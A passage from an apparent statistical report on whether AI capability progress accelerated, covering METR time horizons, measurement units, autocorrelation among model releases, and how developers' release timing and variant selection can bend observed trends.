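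A doubling time of 3.6 months is also a tenfold rise each year, so the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* expected had not appeared by then. At that pace, a time horizon of one week would grow to one month in about seven months, in mid-2027. That date is before Moss's 95% interval for a straight line, which begins in March 2028, but inside the interval for the quadratic. These results favour some kind of acceleration over both a plateau and METR's original trend. A plateau could still come later, but its date can't be predicted from the shape of the curve so far.

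### The choice of units

Climate scientists disagree about whether warming sped up, but they all measure it in degrees. AI researchers have to choose a unit, and their choice can create or remove a break. Here are two made-up time horizons, measured once a year.

| Series (minutes) | Slope ratio in minutes | Slope ratio in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 | 4 | 1 |
| 10, 50, 90, 130, 170 | 1 | 0.29 |

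The slope ratio compares the last two years with the first two. The first series' pace quadruples when measured in minutes but stays constant when measured in doublings. The second series grows steadily in minutes, but the growth of its logarithm slows sharply. Both calculations are correct, and a changepoint test would give a valid result for whichever scale the analyst chose.

METR plots doublings, which is sensible because going from one minute to two probably takes more progress than going from 100 minutes to 101. ECI's units come from its assumption that the same S-shaped curve links capability to score on every benchmark. METR's estimates for Anthropic's index showed how much modelling assumptions can change a slope ratio.

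The same task results can give very different growth rates depending on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the ordinary 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Human and AI success rates both fall as tasks get longer, so a small rise in the AI curve moves the point where the two curves cross a long way.

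Some comparisons hold under any rescaling that keeps models in the same order. If one company takes a year to go from 130 to 140 on an index and another takes six months, the second still takes half as long after rescaling, because both covered the same range. A slope break in a single rising series may not hold, because the fast and slow parts cover different ranges, and rescaling can stretch one more than the other.

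### The flat stretch in METR's tasks

METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by replacing the straight line it implies with a flexible curve, shared by all the AI systems, and estimating each task's difficulty from which systems could solve it. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with each doubling over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Their method also predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, on all twelve measures.

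An AI system that can do 2-minute tasks is therefore not far from doing 30-minute ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold rises. To see what this could do to a trend, suppose that AI improves at a constant rate, normally enough to double the horizon every seven months. Suppose also that the whole stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is only as hard to cross as one ordinary doubling. (That last figure is invented, to stand for "nearly flat".)

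| Stretch of human time | Doublings | Months taken | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds to 2 minutes | 3 | 21 | 7 |
| 2 to 30 minutes | 3.9 | 7 | 1.8 |
| 30 minutes to 4 hours | 3 | 21 | 7 |

An analyst who put a break at 2 minutes would find 6.9 doublings in the next 28 months, or one every 4.1 months. That looks just like the change in doubling time from seven months to four that METR suggested for 2024, yet in this example AI progress never sped up. The timing also weakens the case for a 2024 acceleration, because the frontier crossed most of the flat stretch in the two years between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of about 50 minutes in February 2025.

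However, this explanation predicts that doubling times should return to seven months once models pass 30 minutes, and they didn't. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, nearly a year later, the horizon rose from about 50 minutes to about 12 hours, entirely above the flat stretch, doubling about every three months. Even at 5.3 hours, the bottom of Opus 4.6's 95% interval, the doubling time is only a little over four months.

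By luck, the distortion also seems to have had little effect on METR's published trend. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability directly, on a scale where one extra unit multiplies its odds of success on every task by the same factor. METR's horizons matched the rescaled abilities almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's corrected horizons did. They think this is because METR's straight line depends on tasks of every length, so a local flat stretch barely changes it. If so, METR's original horizons are a better guide to the pace of improvement, even though the corrected ones are better estimates of which tasks a model can do.

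The tasks in this analysis go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising evenly beyond that length. Progress would appear to surge if difficulty flattened again among week-long tasks, and to stall if it rose steeply there.

### Errors in the human times

The human times themselves may also be wrong. METR usually averages the times of the people who succeeded, often only a few for each task, and relies on an expert's estimate where it has no valid measurement. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how this uncertainty affects the trend. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

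This makes sense, because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor adds a constant to the logarithm, which shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months it would change when models reach a given level by roughly five months.

The check doesn't contradict Nguyen and Fithian, who asked how human time relates to difficulty for AI. It also doesn't rule out a bias that ErnestScribbler points out: METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If the people who did the 8-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the 1-hour tasks, then the three apparent doublings between those lengths are really four, and an apparent doubling time of four months over that range is really three months. METR's graph would then understate the recent pace. The post asks METR for the data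 needed to test this.

### Ceilings and floors

The trend in a score capped at 100% bends even when capability rises steadily. Suppose capability rises by exactly one unit a year and a benchmark follows the usual S-shaped curve. The yearly scores might then be 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. The yearly gain grows from 7 points to 23 and then shrinks back to 7, so an analyst working with percentages would find an acceleration and later a slowdown. ECI and METR's horizon correct for this by estimating capability from the scores, but scores close to the ceiling provide very little information about capability.

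Opus 4.6 had nearly reached the ceiling of METR's task suite. The interval for its time horizon, 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the faster recent rate. A slope break among models measured this imprecisely would have to be very large to be detectable.

The remedy is to add harder tasks, which changes the measuring instrument partway through the record. METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. This is like moving a weather station, except that researchers can often rerun old models on the new tasks, whereas they can't remeasure past temperatures.

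METR enlarged its tests again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the additions included much longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. If METR counted only useful designs, every model so far would score zero, which is a floor effect rather than the ceiling effect of the older tests. The first model to produce a useful design would then appear to have made a sudden leap, however gradually the ability had grown.

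### Perplexity as a yardstick

A measure with no benchmarks in it might avoid many of these problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by how well they predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, and should use the measure in shared safety standards. If a model gives probability pᵢ to the i-th word fragment of a text that really came next, then over N fragments

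loss = −(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ, and perplexity = exp(loss).

The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss on private computer code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. If the loss uses natural logarithms, the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the right fragment rose from about 37% to 47%.

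Loss on a fixed text has a proper unit and can be measured without fitting a difficulty curve, but equal steps in loss needn't be equal steps in ability. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some abilities stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell below a threshold, even on measures that give partial credit. So a steady fall in loss can accompany a sudden gain in ability, and not every such jump comes from all-or-nothing scoring.

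In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but doubted that loss alone could support a limit on AI development. Kaplan objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that capping it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are not comparable.

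The first objection matters most for finding breaks. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported in The Rupture Brief, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have almost the same loss, near 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. That 15.5-point gap equals about a year of progress at Anthropic's pre-2026 rate, and all of it came after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* reports a similar result for open-weight reasoning models. At equal perplexity, their ECI still rose 52% as fast as the frontier for such models, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%.

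Perplexity therefore can't show whether progress sped up in 2024, because it doesn't measure the effects of the technique most often given as the cause. It could still help locate the cause of a break. If the capability scores of a company's models start rising faster while their loss keeps falling at the old rate, the change probably came from later training or from how the models are used, provided the company measured loss on the same text throughout.

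## Whether successive model releases are independent observations

The strength of the evidence for a break also depends on how many independent observations a release series contains. The p-values given so far for AI data assume that each model's deviation from the trend is independent of the others. But if a model above the trend is more likely to be followed by another above it, 17 models carry less information than 17 independent measurements, and a chance run of models above the trend can look like a change in the rate of progress.

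### Where the dependence comes from

One reason successive releases may not be independent is that developers often train several from the same base model, so a strength or weakness in the base can turn up in all of them. *LLM DNA* (2025) compared models by their behaviour alone and recovered much of their family tree, including the step from Llama 2 to Llama 3, without using release dates. Related models also make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one collection of results and 60% in another, about double the baseline or more. In the first collection, having the same developer added about 7 percentage points.

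Errors shared by only some models are a problem, especially if those models came out around the same time. Errors common to all models don't matter here, because raising every score by the same amount moves the whole trend line without bending it.

Releases that share a base model don't necessarily share an error, though. *The One-Word Census* (2026) measured how unusual models' one-word answers were. Two DeepSeek releases from the same lineage, V3-0324 and V3.2, scored 1.61 and 3.23, a gap the study attributes to post-training. The study also shows how a change in the mix of models can produce a trend. Across 58 models from six developers, answers became more conventional over successive releases (p = 0.042). Once the analysis compared small models only with small ones and flagships only with flagships, most of the trend disappeared (p = 0.42).

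Shared tests and graders are another source of dependence. TasteVal's models share one coding system and eight tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn report that the errors of different models are highly correlated, mainly because a different choice of tasks would move many multipliers together, so they trust the trend more than any single model's multiplier.

Their scale could create a more local error. They compare each model with whichever of three references is closest in date (GPT-4, the human experts or Opus 5.0), then convert the results to one scale. A wrong conversion factor would shift a whole group of neighbouring models and create a step where one reference replaces another. But the reference changes around the end of 2024 and in mid-2026, while the reported break is in December 2025. The break also appeared in at least 91% of bootstrap draws when they compared every model directly with the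 experts.

In a fitted index such as ECI, models' capability estimates share errors through the benchmarks they have in common. Ho and colleagues estimated all capabilities and difficulties together from 1,324 scores, only about seven per model. They think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them yet. A model's estimated capability is the benchmark's difficulty plus an amount that depends on the model's score, so if the difficulty is too high, the capability is too high for every model whose estimate relies on that benchmark. Those are mostly recent models, so the end of the curve could look too steep until more results come in.

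Including only record-setting models in the series makes their errors dependent, even if the errors were independent before selection. Suppose two models are equally capable, their scores have independent normal errors, and the second enters only if it beats the first. Among the pairs that pass, the two errors have a correlation of 0.47, because when the first score is lucky, the second must be even luckier to enter. The correlation falls to 0.30 if the second model is truly better by one standard deviation of the noise, and to 0.14 if it is better by two. The scores of Epoch's 17 record-setting models rose by roughly 3 points a step and scattered by about 3 points, so the entry rule alone could plausibly produce a correlation of about 0.3.

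Whether one model sets a record can also affect the chance that the next one does. *Correlations between record events in sequences of random variables* (Wergen, Franke and Krug, 2011) studies independent measurements with a steadily rising average and finds that records can be positively or negatively correlated, depending on the distribution of the noise. *Records and sequences of records from random variables with a linear trend* (2010) reports that these correlations seem to fade as the rise becomes large compared with the noise.

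### One score copied to every day

A short series can look much longer if the analyst repeats the best score every day until a new record appears, because an ordinary test counts the copies as new evidence. Suppose each of 17 scores appears 60 times. Both sums of squared errors in the F statistic grow 60-fold, which cancels out, but the number of points minus parameters rises from 13 to 1,016. F becomes 78 times larger, so an unremarkable 1.5 becomes 117. Epoch's first bend, which improved on a straight line by 3.4 BIC points, would improve on it by more than 500.

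Epoch AI used its daily series to compare forecasts rather than to calculate p-values, and it checked the rankings by dropping blocks of consecutive days. Dropping single days would have tested almost nothing, because neighboring days usually have the same score.

### Correlation across uneven gaps

The equal time steps of the AR(1) model don't suit model releases. The usual solution is to let the correlation decay with elapsed time:

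correlation = φ^(gap)

where φ is now the correlation across one unit of time. *Discrete- vs. Continuous-Time Modeling of Unequally Spaced Experience Sampling Method Data* uses a model of this kind for psychological surveys taken at irregular times. If φ is 0.5 over three months, two models released a week apart have a correlation of 0.95, and two released six months apart have one of 0.25.

The formula needs an adjustment for AI models, because it implies that two models released on the same day have identical errors. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, released nine days apart, scored about five points apart on AECI. Multiplying the correlation by a constant below 1 allows for differences between models. An analyst can also add a correlation for models from the same family, since two Opus models released a year apart may have more in common than two models from rival companies released in the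 same week.

Every addition brings another unknown number to estimate, and the data can barely support one.

### Estimating φ from a short series

Estimates of φ from short series are imprecise and, on average, too low. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) gives the bias of the standard estimator as about −(1 + 4φ)/T, where T is the number of points. With 17 points, the average estimate is about 0.32 when the true φ is 0.5, and about 0.17 when it is 0.3.

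Fitting a break makes this worse, because the two lines follow part of the correlated noise. Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, simulated series with two lines and a known break date. All the methods they tried underestimated φ in short series, and with fewer than 24 points the estimates were often negative. The Durbin-Watson test, a common check for autocorrelation, detected it in only 26% of series with 24 points and a φ of 0.8, and never detected it with fewer than 12 points. In series that short, ignoring autocorrelation gave more accurate confidence intervals than trying to correct for it.

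Leaving out a real bend has the opposite effect. So does leaving out a shift in level, a problem that *Autocorrelation Test under Frequent Mean Shifts* (2025) also describes. A single line through a bent series runs below the data at both ends and above them in the middle, so neighbouring residuals tend to have the same sign. The residuals around TasteVal's single line have this pattern, so an analyst who estimated φ from them would count the proposed break as evidence of correlation.

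Gallagher, Lund and colleagues (2021), in *Autocovariance Estimation in the Presence of Changepoints*, avoid this by using the differences between successive values, because a shift in level affects only one difference. The method did well in simulations with 1,000 points, but it isn't designed for slope breaks or very short series. The made-up slope-break series from the first section has 12 points and independent noise, so the true φ is zero. Here are three estimates of φ for that series.

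| Method | Estimated φ |
|---|---|
| Using the true noise, which a real analyst never sees | −0.57 |
| Using residuals from a single line | 0.30 |
| Using differences between successive values | 0.56 |

Even with the noise in plain view, 12 points give an estimate far from the truth.

### TasteVal's statistic at different values of φ

TasteVal's F of 26.5 is the natural statistic to test, because its bootstrap p-value seems to assume independent errors. Jaffe and Sherburn don't mention resampling in blocks or any other step that would keep neighbouring residuals together.

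A rough correction for autocorrelation is to divide F by the variance inflation factor, (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). In two of Jaffe and Sherburn's other results, an F of 7.2 had a p-value of 0.12 and an F of 14.5 had a p-value of 0.003. The p-values for the reduced F values, in the table rows below φ = 0, are interpolated or extrapolated from those two results.

| φ between neighbouring models | Rescaled F | Approximate p-value |
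|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.5 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | 14.3 | 0.003 |
| 0.4 | 11.4 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 8.8 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 6.6 | 0.16 |

This illustration is approximate because nobody knows φ for these models. The formula for the factor is derived for averages of long series, and a short series departs from it in two ways. Correlation inflates the variance of a slope change by less than the formula gives, but the fitted lines also follow some of the correlated noise, so the residuals understate the error. For 17 evenly spaced points with a bend in the middle, these two effects nearly cancel. F is inflated by a factor of about 1.8 at φ = 0.3 and 2.9 at φ = 0.5, compared with 1.9 and 3 from the formula.

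TasteVal's models, however, came out at uneven intervals. Six of the 17 came out over nearly two and a half years before the break, and the other eleven came out at about one a month after it. If correlation decays with the time between releases, the early models are almost independent, but the later ones are still correlated. With a φ of 0.5 per month, an average over the eleven later models would be about as precise as an average over four independent ones.

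The published multipliers show little sign of such strong correlation. Opus 4.6 scored 0.40 in February 2026, GPT-5.4 scored 0.21 in March and Opus 4.7 scored 0.50 in April. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 0.59, against 0.84 for Opus 4.8. Consecutive releases often come from rival companies, and the scores rise and fall from one to the next, which lowers the correlation between them. Jaffe and Sherburn also kept GPT-5.4 in the fit although it set no record, so the entry rule adds less dependence here than in ECI.

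The zigzag suggests that models from the same developer share errors. Only one of the six models before the break came from Anthropic, compared with six of the eleven from the break onwards. If Claude models suit the test unusually well, perhaps because a Claude model also writes the code, their larger share would raise the later scores. But the scores of OpenAI's models alone also accelerate. They rose from 0.03 to 0.12 between June 2023 and August 2025, or two doublings in 26 months, and then to 1.60 with GPT-6 Astra, nearly four more doublings in little over a year. A φ of 0.5 between neighbouring models therefore looks too pessimistic, and the break would probably remain after a reasonable correction.

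Epoch's first ECI bend is much more fragile. Its F statistic was about 10, with a p-value of about 0.04 after a rough correction for the search. A φ of only 0.1 would reduce F to about 8.2 and raise the p-value to about 0.07, and the rule for which models enter the series could easily produce a higher φ.

### The smallest detectable slope ratio

Assuming a high φ to be safe can hide a real break, because it may correct for correlation that isn't there. In *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*, Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) applied a test for AR(1) noise to simulated data with independent noise. When the shift in level was small, even a moderate assumed φ reduced the detection rate almost to zero. When the shift was ten times larger, the test still worked well with an assumed φ of 0.9. Their series were long and the changes were shifts in level, but the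 same point applies here, and the correction matters most when the change is modest compared with the noise.

Suppose a new model comes out every three months for four years, giving 17 observations. The index grows by 8 points a year at first, the models scatter by 3 points around the trend, and the slope changes halfway through without a jump. These figures are close to Epoch's. The table gives the slope ratio needed for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level.

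| Errors | Date named beforehand | Date found by searching |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| φ = 0.3 over three months | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| φ = 0.5 over three months | 2.5 | 3.0 |

(The last column uses the same rough correction for searching as before.)

An analyst who had to search for the date of a change would therefore often miss a doubling of the pace in a series like this, even if the errors were independent. If the errors were correlated, the pace might have to triple for the analyst to detect the change. Failing to find a break in ECI is weak evidence that the pace stayed the same, as was failing to find one in global temperatures.

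More models help only if their errors are independent. In that case, doubling the number of releases over the same four years would lower the first figure in the table from 1.9 to about 1.6. If φ is instead 0.5 over three months and the correlation decays with time, the extra models would hardly help, because each one falls between two others that already share most of its error. The analyst needs a longer record. Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, simulated breaks at known dates with a φ of 0.5 between neighbouring points. The smallest detectable increase in slope, on the study's scale, fell from 50% with 20 points to 15% with 60. Results with ten points were unreliable.

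### Bootstraps that keep the dependence

A bootstrap can allow for correlation if the simulated series contain it. In an autoregressive bootstrap, the analyst fits a single line, chooses a value of φ and generates new errors in order of release:

new error = φ^(gap) × previous error + a fresh random part

The fresh part is larger after a long gap, so that the total variance stays the same. The rest of the procedure matches TasteVal's own bootstrap. Applied to TasteVal, the procedure would replace the rough rescaling above with a proper calculation.

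A block bootstrap needs no value of φ. The analyst draws runs of perhaps three or four neighbouring residuals and joins them into a new series, which preserves the dependence within each run. However, 17 models give only 14 different runs of four, and because releases are unevenly spaced, one run may cover two years and another two months. Residuals from a single line also contain any real bend, so the blocks would carry pieces of it into series that should have none. Residuals from the two-line fit avoid that problem but understate the correlation. Block bootstrapping therefore suits a monitoring log with hundreds of points much better than a release series.

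Since the data can't determine φ, an analyst does best to repeat the autoregressive bootstrap for several values, say from 0 to 0.6, and report the value at which the break stops being significant. By the rough calculations here, that value is about 0.5 for TasteVal and about 0.05 for Epoch's first ECI bend. Readers who disagree about how strongly neighbouring models' errors are correlated could then see whether their disagreement changes the conclusion.

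## What changes when developers choose the release date

An AI model enters a release series on the day its developer chooses, and that choice often depends on how well the model performs. Meteorologists, by contrast, read a thermometer on schedule whatever the temperature. A company may rush out a model that beats a rival's, keep a disappointing one for another month of training, or never release it. If companies change how they make these decisions, the trend's slope can change even though their research continues at the same pace.

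This objection is more fundamental than the ones about trends, searching and autocorrelation, because those concern how an analyst should treat a list of dates and scores, while this one is that the list itself may be misleading. An analyst could use a changepoint test to correctly find that released models began to improve faster, and still be wrong to conclude that AI research had sped up. Waiting for more releases wouldn't help if developers kept choosing the dates in the same way.

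### Measuring where the values are high

Statisticians call this informative observation times. People see a doctor more often when they are ill, so their medical records make them look sicker than they usually are. The spatial equivalent is preferential sampling. An agency that puts most of its air monitors near factories will overestimate pollution across the region. *On Ignorability of Preferential Sampling in Geostatistics* (2025) cites work on ocean temperatures measured by sensors attached to animals. This example is closer to AI releases because the animals swim where the water suits them.

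The standard model comes from Diggle, Menezes and Su's *Geostatistical Inference under Preferential Sampling* (2010). It makes the density of measurements depend on the quantity itself:

density of measurements at x = exp(α + βS(x))

Here S(x) is the true value at place x, and α sets the overall number of measurements. *MCEM and SAEM Algorithms for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2021) explains that β controls how strongly the choice of places depends on the values there. If β is zero, the analyst can ignore how people chose the places. If β is positive, high values are oversampled, and if it is negative, low values are.

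When S follows a normal distribution with variance σ², the bias is βσ². The chance of sampling a place with value s is proportional to exp(βs), and multiplying a normal curve by exp(βs) moves its centre by βσ² without changing its width. With σ = 1 and β = 1.5, the average measurement is 1.5 units too high.

For AI, dates take the place of locations, and S is how far a developer's best finished model lies above or below its long-run trend. Competition should make β positive, because a company with an unusually good model wants to show it off. Caution about dangerous abilities should make β negative, because companies have most reason to hold back their strongest models. A constant bias in either direction shifts the whole line without changing its slope, but a change in β distorts the slope. If the bias went from half a standard deviation upwards to half a standard deviation downwards, later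 scores would fall by a full standard deviation. With Epoch's scatter of about 3 points, that would hide four or five months of progress at 8 points a year.

*Optimal Design in Geostatistics under Preferential Sampling* (2015) treats preferential sampling as a kind of adaptive design, in which earlier choices can influence later ones, and connects it to publication bias. If a company times its next release by looking only at scores already in the data, an analyst with the right model for those scores can ignore the timing. The timing causes problems when it depends on results the analyst never sees. For example, the score of a model the company decided not to release is missing from the data, like an unpublished negative result from a medical trial.

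Diggle and his co-authors correct for the bias by modelling the locations and the measurements together. *Exact Bayesian Inference for Geostatistical Models under Preferential Sampling* (2022) reports that this works, whereas the ordinary analysis gives biased estimates and predictions. The correction would be hard to apply to AI releases. It estimates β from whether measurements cluster where values are high, and AI releases cluster at the high end because models now come out more often than they did in 2023. But that may reflect larger budgets and more competitors, and 17 releases are too few to separate those causes from a preference for good scores.

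### How a changing delay bends the line

Even a developer that releases every model it trains can bend its trend, because there is a gap between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose capability rises by b points a year according to the date on which training ends, and a model released at time r has waited for D(r). Its training ended at r − D(r), so

score at release date r = a + b(r − D(r))

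The slope an analyst sees is b(1 − D′), where b is the true slope and D′ is the rate at which the release delay changes. If the delay is constant, D′ is zero, so the line shifts to the right but keeps the correct slope. If the delay changes by five months over a year, the observed slope is off by about 42%.

| Delay at start of year | Delay at end of year | Months of progress in the year's releases | Apparent slope ratio |
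|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 1 month | 17 | 1.42 |
| 3 months | 1 month | 14 | 1.17 |
| 1 month | 6 months | 7 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the model released at the start of the year finished training six months before its release, and the one released at the end of the year finished one month before, so the models finished training 17 months apart even though they were released 12 months apart.

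A shrinking delay can't keep a trend steep for long, because the delay can't fall below zero. Once it settles at one month, the slope returns to b and the series stays five months ahead of where it would have been. An analyst with enough data would then find two slope breaks, one upward and one downward. If the delay instead falls suddenly between one model and the next, the series jumps. At 15 points a year, a five-month cut in the delay would produce a jump of about 6 points, roughly the size of Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's old trend.

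The same formula shows how much the delay would have to shrink to explain the accelerations already described. The table assumes that delays were steady before each break and that the analysts dated models by release.

| Series | Published slope ratio | Months of data after the break | Fall in delay that would explain it all | Ratio left after a three-month fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's first ECI bend | 1.85 | 20 | 17 months | 1.6 |
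| METR's estimate for Anthropic | 1.9 | 12 | 11 months | 1.5 |
| TasteVal's compute multiplier | 4.7 | about 10 | about 37 months | 3.6 |

Delays alone didn't cause these breaks. To produce the one in METR's ratio, Anthropic would have had to hold back finished models for at least 11 months each until October 2025. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". A company that held back each model for 11 months would have been selling models far behind its rivals' best.

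A fall of three months is more plausible, and it would reduce METR's central estimate to about 1.5 and the bottom of its 95% interval from 1.5 to 1.2. The objection therefore doesn't fully explain the acceleration, but it is a reason to doubt the exact ratio, particularly when a policy threshold is set at 2.

### Lucky scores and discarded variants

Developers also choose which models to release. Suppose a company releases a model only if its score beats a fixed bar, and the score has normal measurement error. If the model's true ability is exactly at the bar, half of such models pass, and their scores are on average 0.8 standard deviations of the measurement error too high. If the true ability is two standard deviations above the bar, nearly all pass and the average error is only about 0.06 standard deviations. The record-setting rule favors models with lucky scores in the same way, but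 the analyst applies it after the developer has already chosen which models to release.

Again, the slope changes because the amount of luck in the released scores changes. For example, suppose an index grows by 8 points a year and has a measurement error of 3 points. If the developer goes from releasing everything to releasing only the half with lucky measurement errors, scores would rise by an extra 2.4 points. That rise would appear as a slope ratio of 1.3 if spread over one year, but less than 1.1 if spread over four.

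A developer can benefit more from luck by testing several variants of a model and publishing the one with the highest score. The next table gives that variant's average advantage when all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and normal.

| Variants tested | Average advantage of the best, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
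| 20 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

This happened on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a handful of companies knew they could test variants there privately and publish only the strongest. In its simulation, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points compared with no private testing. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of comparisons instead of half. By the table above, a 50-point gain from 20 variants corresponds to a standard deviation of about 27 points between variants.

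The practice is unfair to companies that don't know about it, but its effect on a trend depends on how the number of variants changes over time. If every developer always tested ten variants, all the scores would be 1.54 standard deviations too high, but the slope would be right. If a developer went from one variant to ten in a single year, its progress that year would be overstated. With a standard deviation of 2 points between variants, growth of 8 points would look like 11, or about 1.4 times as much. Going from ten variants to 20 the next year would add less than a point. To keep a trend artificially steep, the developer would have to keep multiplying the number of variants.

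If the variants differ in ability, the best scorer is probably somewhat better than the others, and releasing it gives users a better model. Retesting with new questions can separate this real advantage from luck in the measurement. If half of the variance among the variants' scores comes from real differences, the winner keeps half of its lead on average. Retesting doesn't remove the effect of having tried more variants, so a rise in the number of attempts could still look like faster progress in research.

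A combined index also gives some protection. When a company picks the variant that scores best on one leaderboard, luck inflates mainly that score, and the other benchmarks in the index dilute the effect. The protection is limited for ECI because the average model in Ho and colleagues' data had only about seven scores, and it disappears if the company chooses the variant using most of the benchmarks in the index.

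### The release decisions of 2026

The "release date" is hard to define for several 2026 releases. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't put it on general sale because of its cybersecurity capabilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time the company had published a model card without selling the model. An analyst could date Mythos Preview by its announcement or leave it out until the public could use it.

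The choice of release date can determine whether the data show a jump. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of Anthropic's old trend. If Anthropic had made it generally available in early September and an analyst had used that date, the model would have fallen on the old trend line. A series limited to generally available models would have continued in April with Opus 4.7, which was close to the old trend.

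Seven weeks after the announcement, Anthropic still had a more capable model than any it sold. Anthropic (2026) concluded in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. This is the negative β described above. Anthropic held back its most capable model because of its capabilities, so generally available models understated the frontier when it was moving fastest.

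The US government affected release dates too. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

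If every model were released 30 days later, a release series would lose one month of progress once and then continue at the same slope. At Anthropic's recent rate of about 29 points a year, the loss would be 2.4 points, too small to distinguish from the scatter in ECI. A rule that delayed only the strongest models for a long time would distort the series more, because it would flatten the line at the top. The June withdrawal does not affect a frontier series, because a record still counts when the model that set it is unavailable. A daily series of the best available Anthropic model would have fallen on 12 June and recovered on 1 July, producing two mean shifts even though what the company could build had not changed.

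On 30 November, Anthropic announced several changes that would affect such a series in different ways. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

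The release pause makes the delay longer without necessarily slowing research. Suppose it lasts three months and Anthropic keeps improving at 29 points a year. If the company then releases the model it had been holding, that model will be about 7 points below the recent trend. If it releases its newest model instead, the series will have a gap and then return to that trend. The same pace of improvement can therefore look like a slowdown or no change, depending on which model the company releases.

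A longer build-up of delays could hide an acceleration almost completely. If progress ran at 1.9 times the old rate while the delay grew from one month to six over a year, the apparent ratio would be 1.9 × 7/12, or about 1.1, and anyone watching only public models would think the pace had barely changed. This seems the more worrying error now, because companies and governments are adding reasons to hold strong models back.

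The pretraining delay differs because training itself starts later. If everything that follows slips by six weeks, scores would be about 3.3 points lower than they would have been on the same date. The slip could be much smaller, since smaller-scale research continues and the January run can use its results. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) describes modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which put the median effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities at only two to three days. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. Two or three days of progress is about 0.2 points on AECI, which is too small for any changepoint test to detect.

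The 14-day wait is meant to slow the use of AI to build better AI. The same modelling suggests that keeping it throughout a rapid take-off would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for legislation, would delay it by about two months. These delays would be real changes in the pace of progress and would affect a series however an analyst dated the models, but they are far too small to detect with the number of models available.

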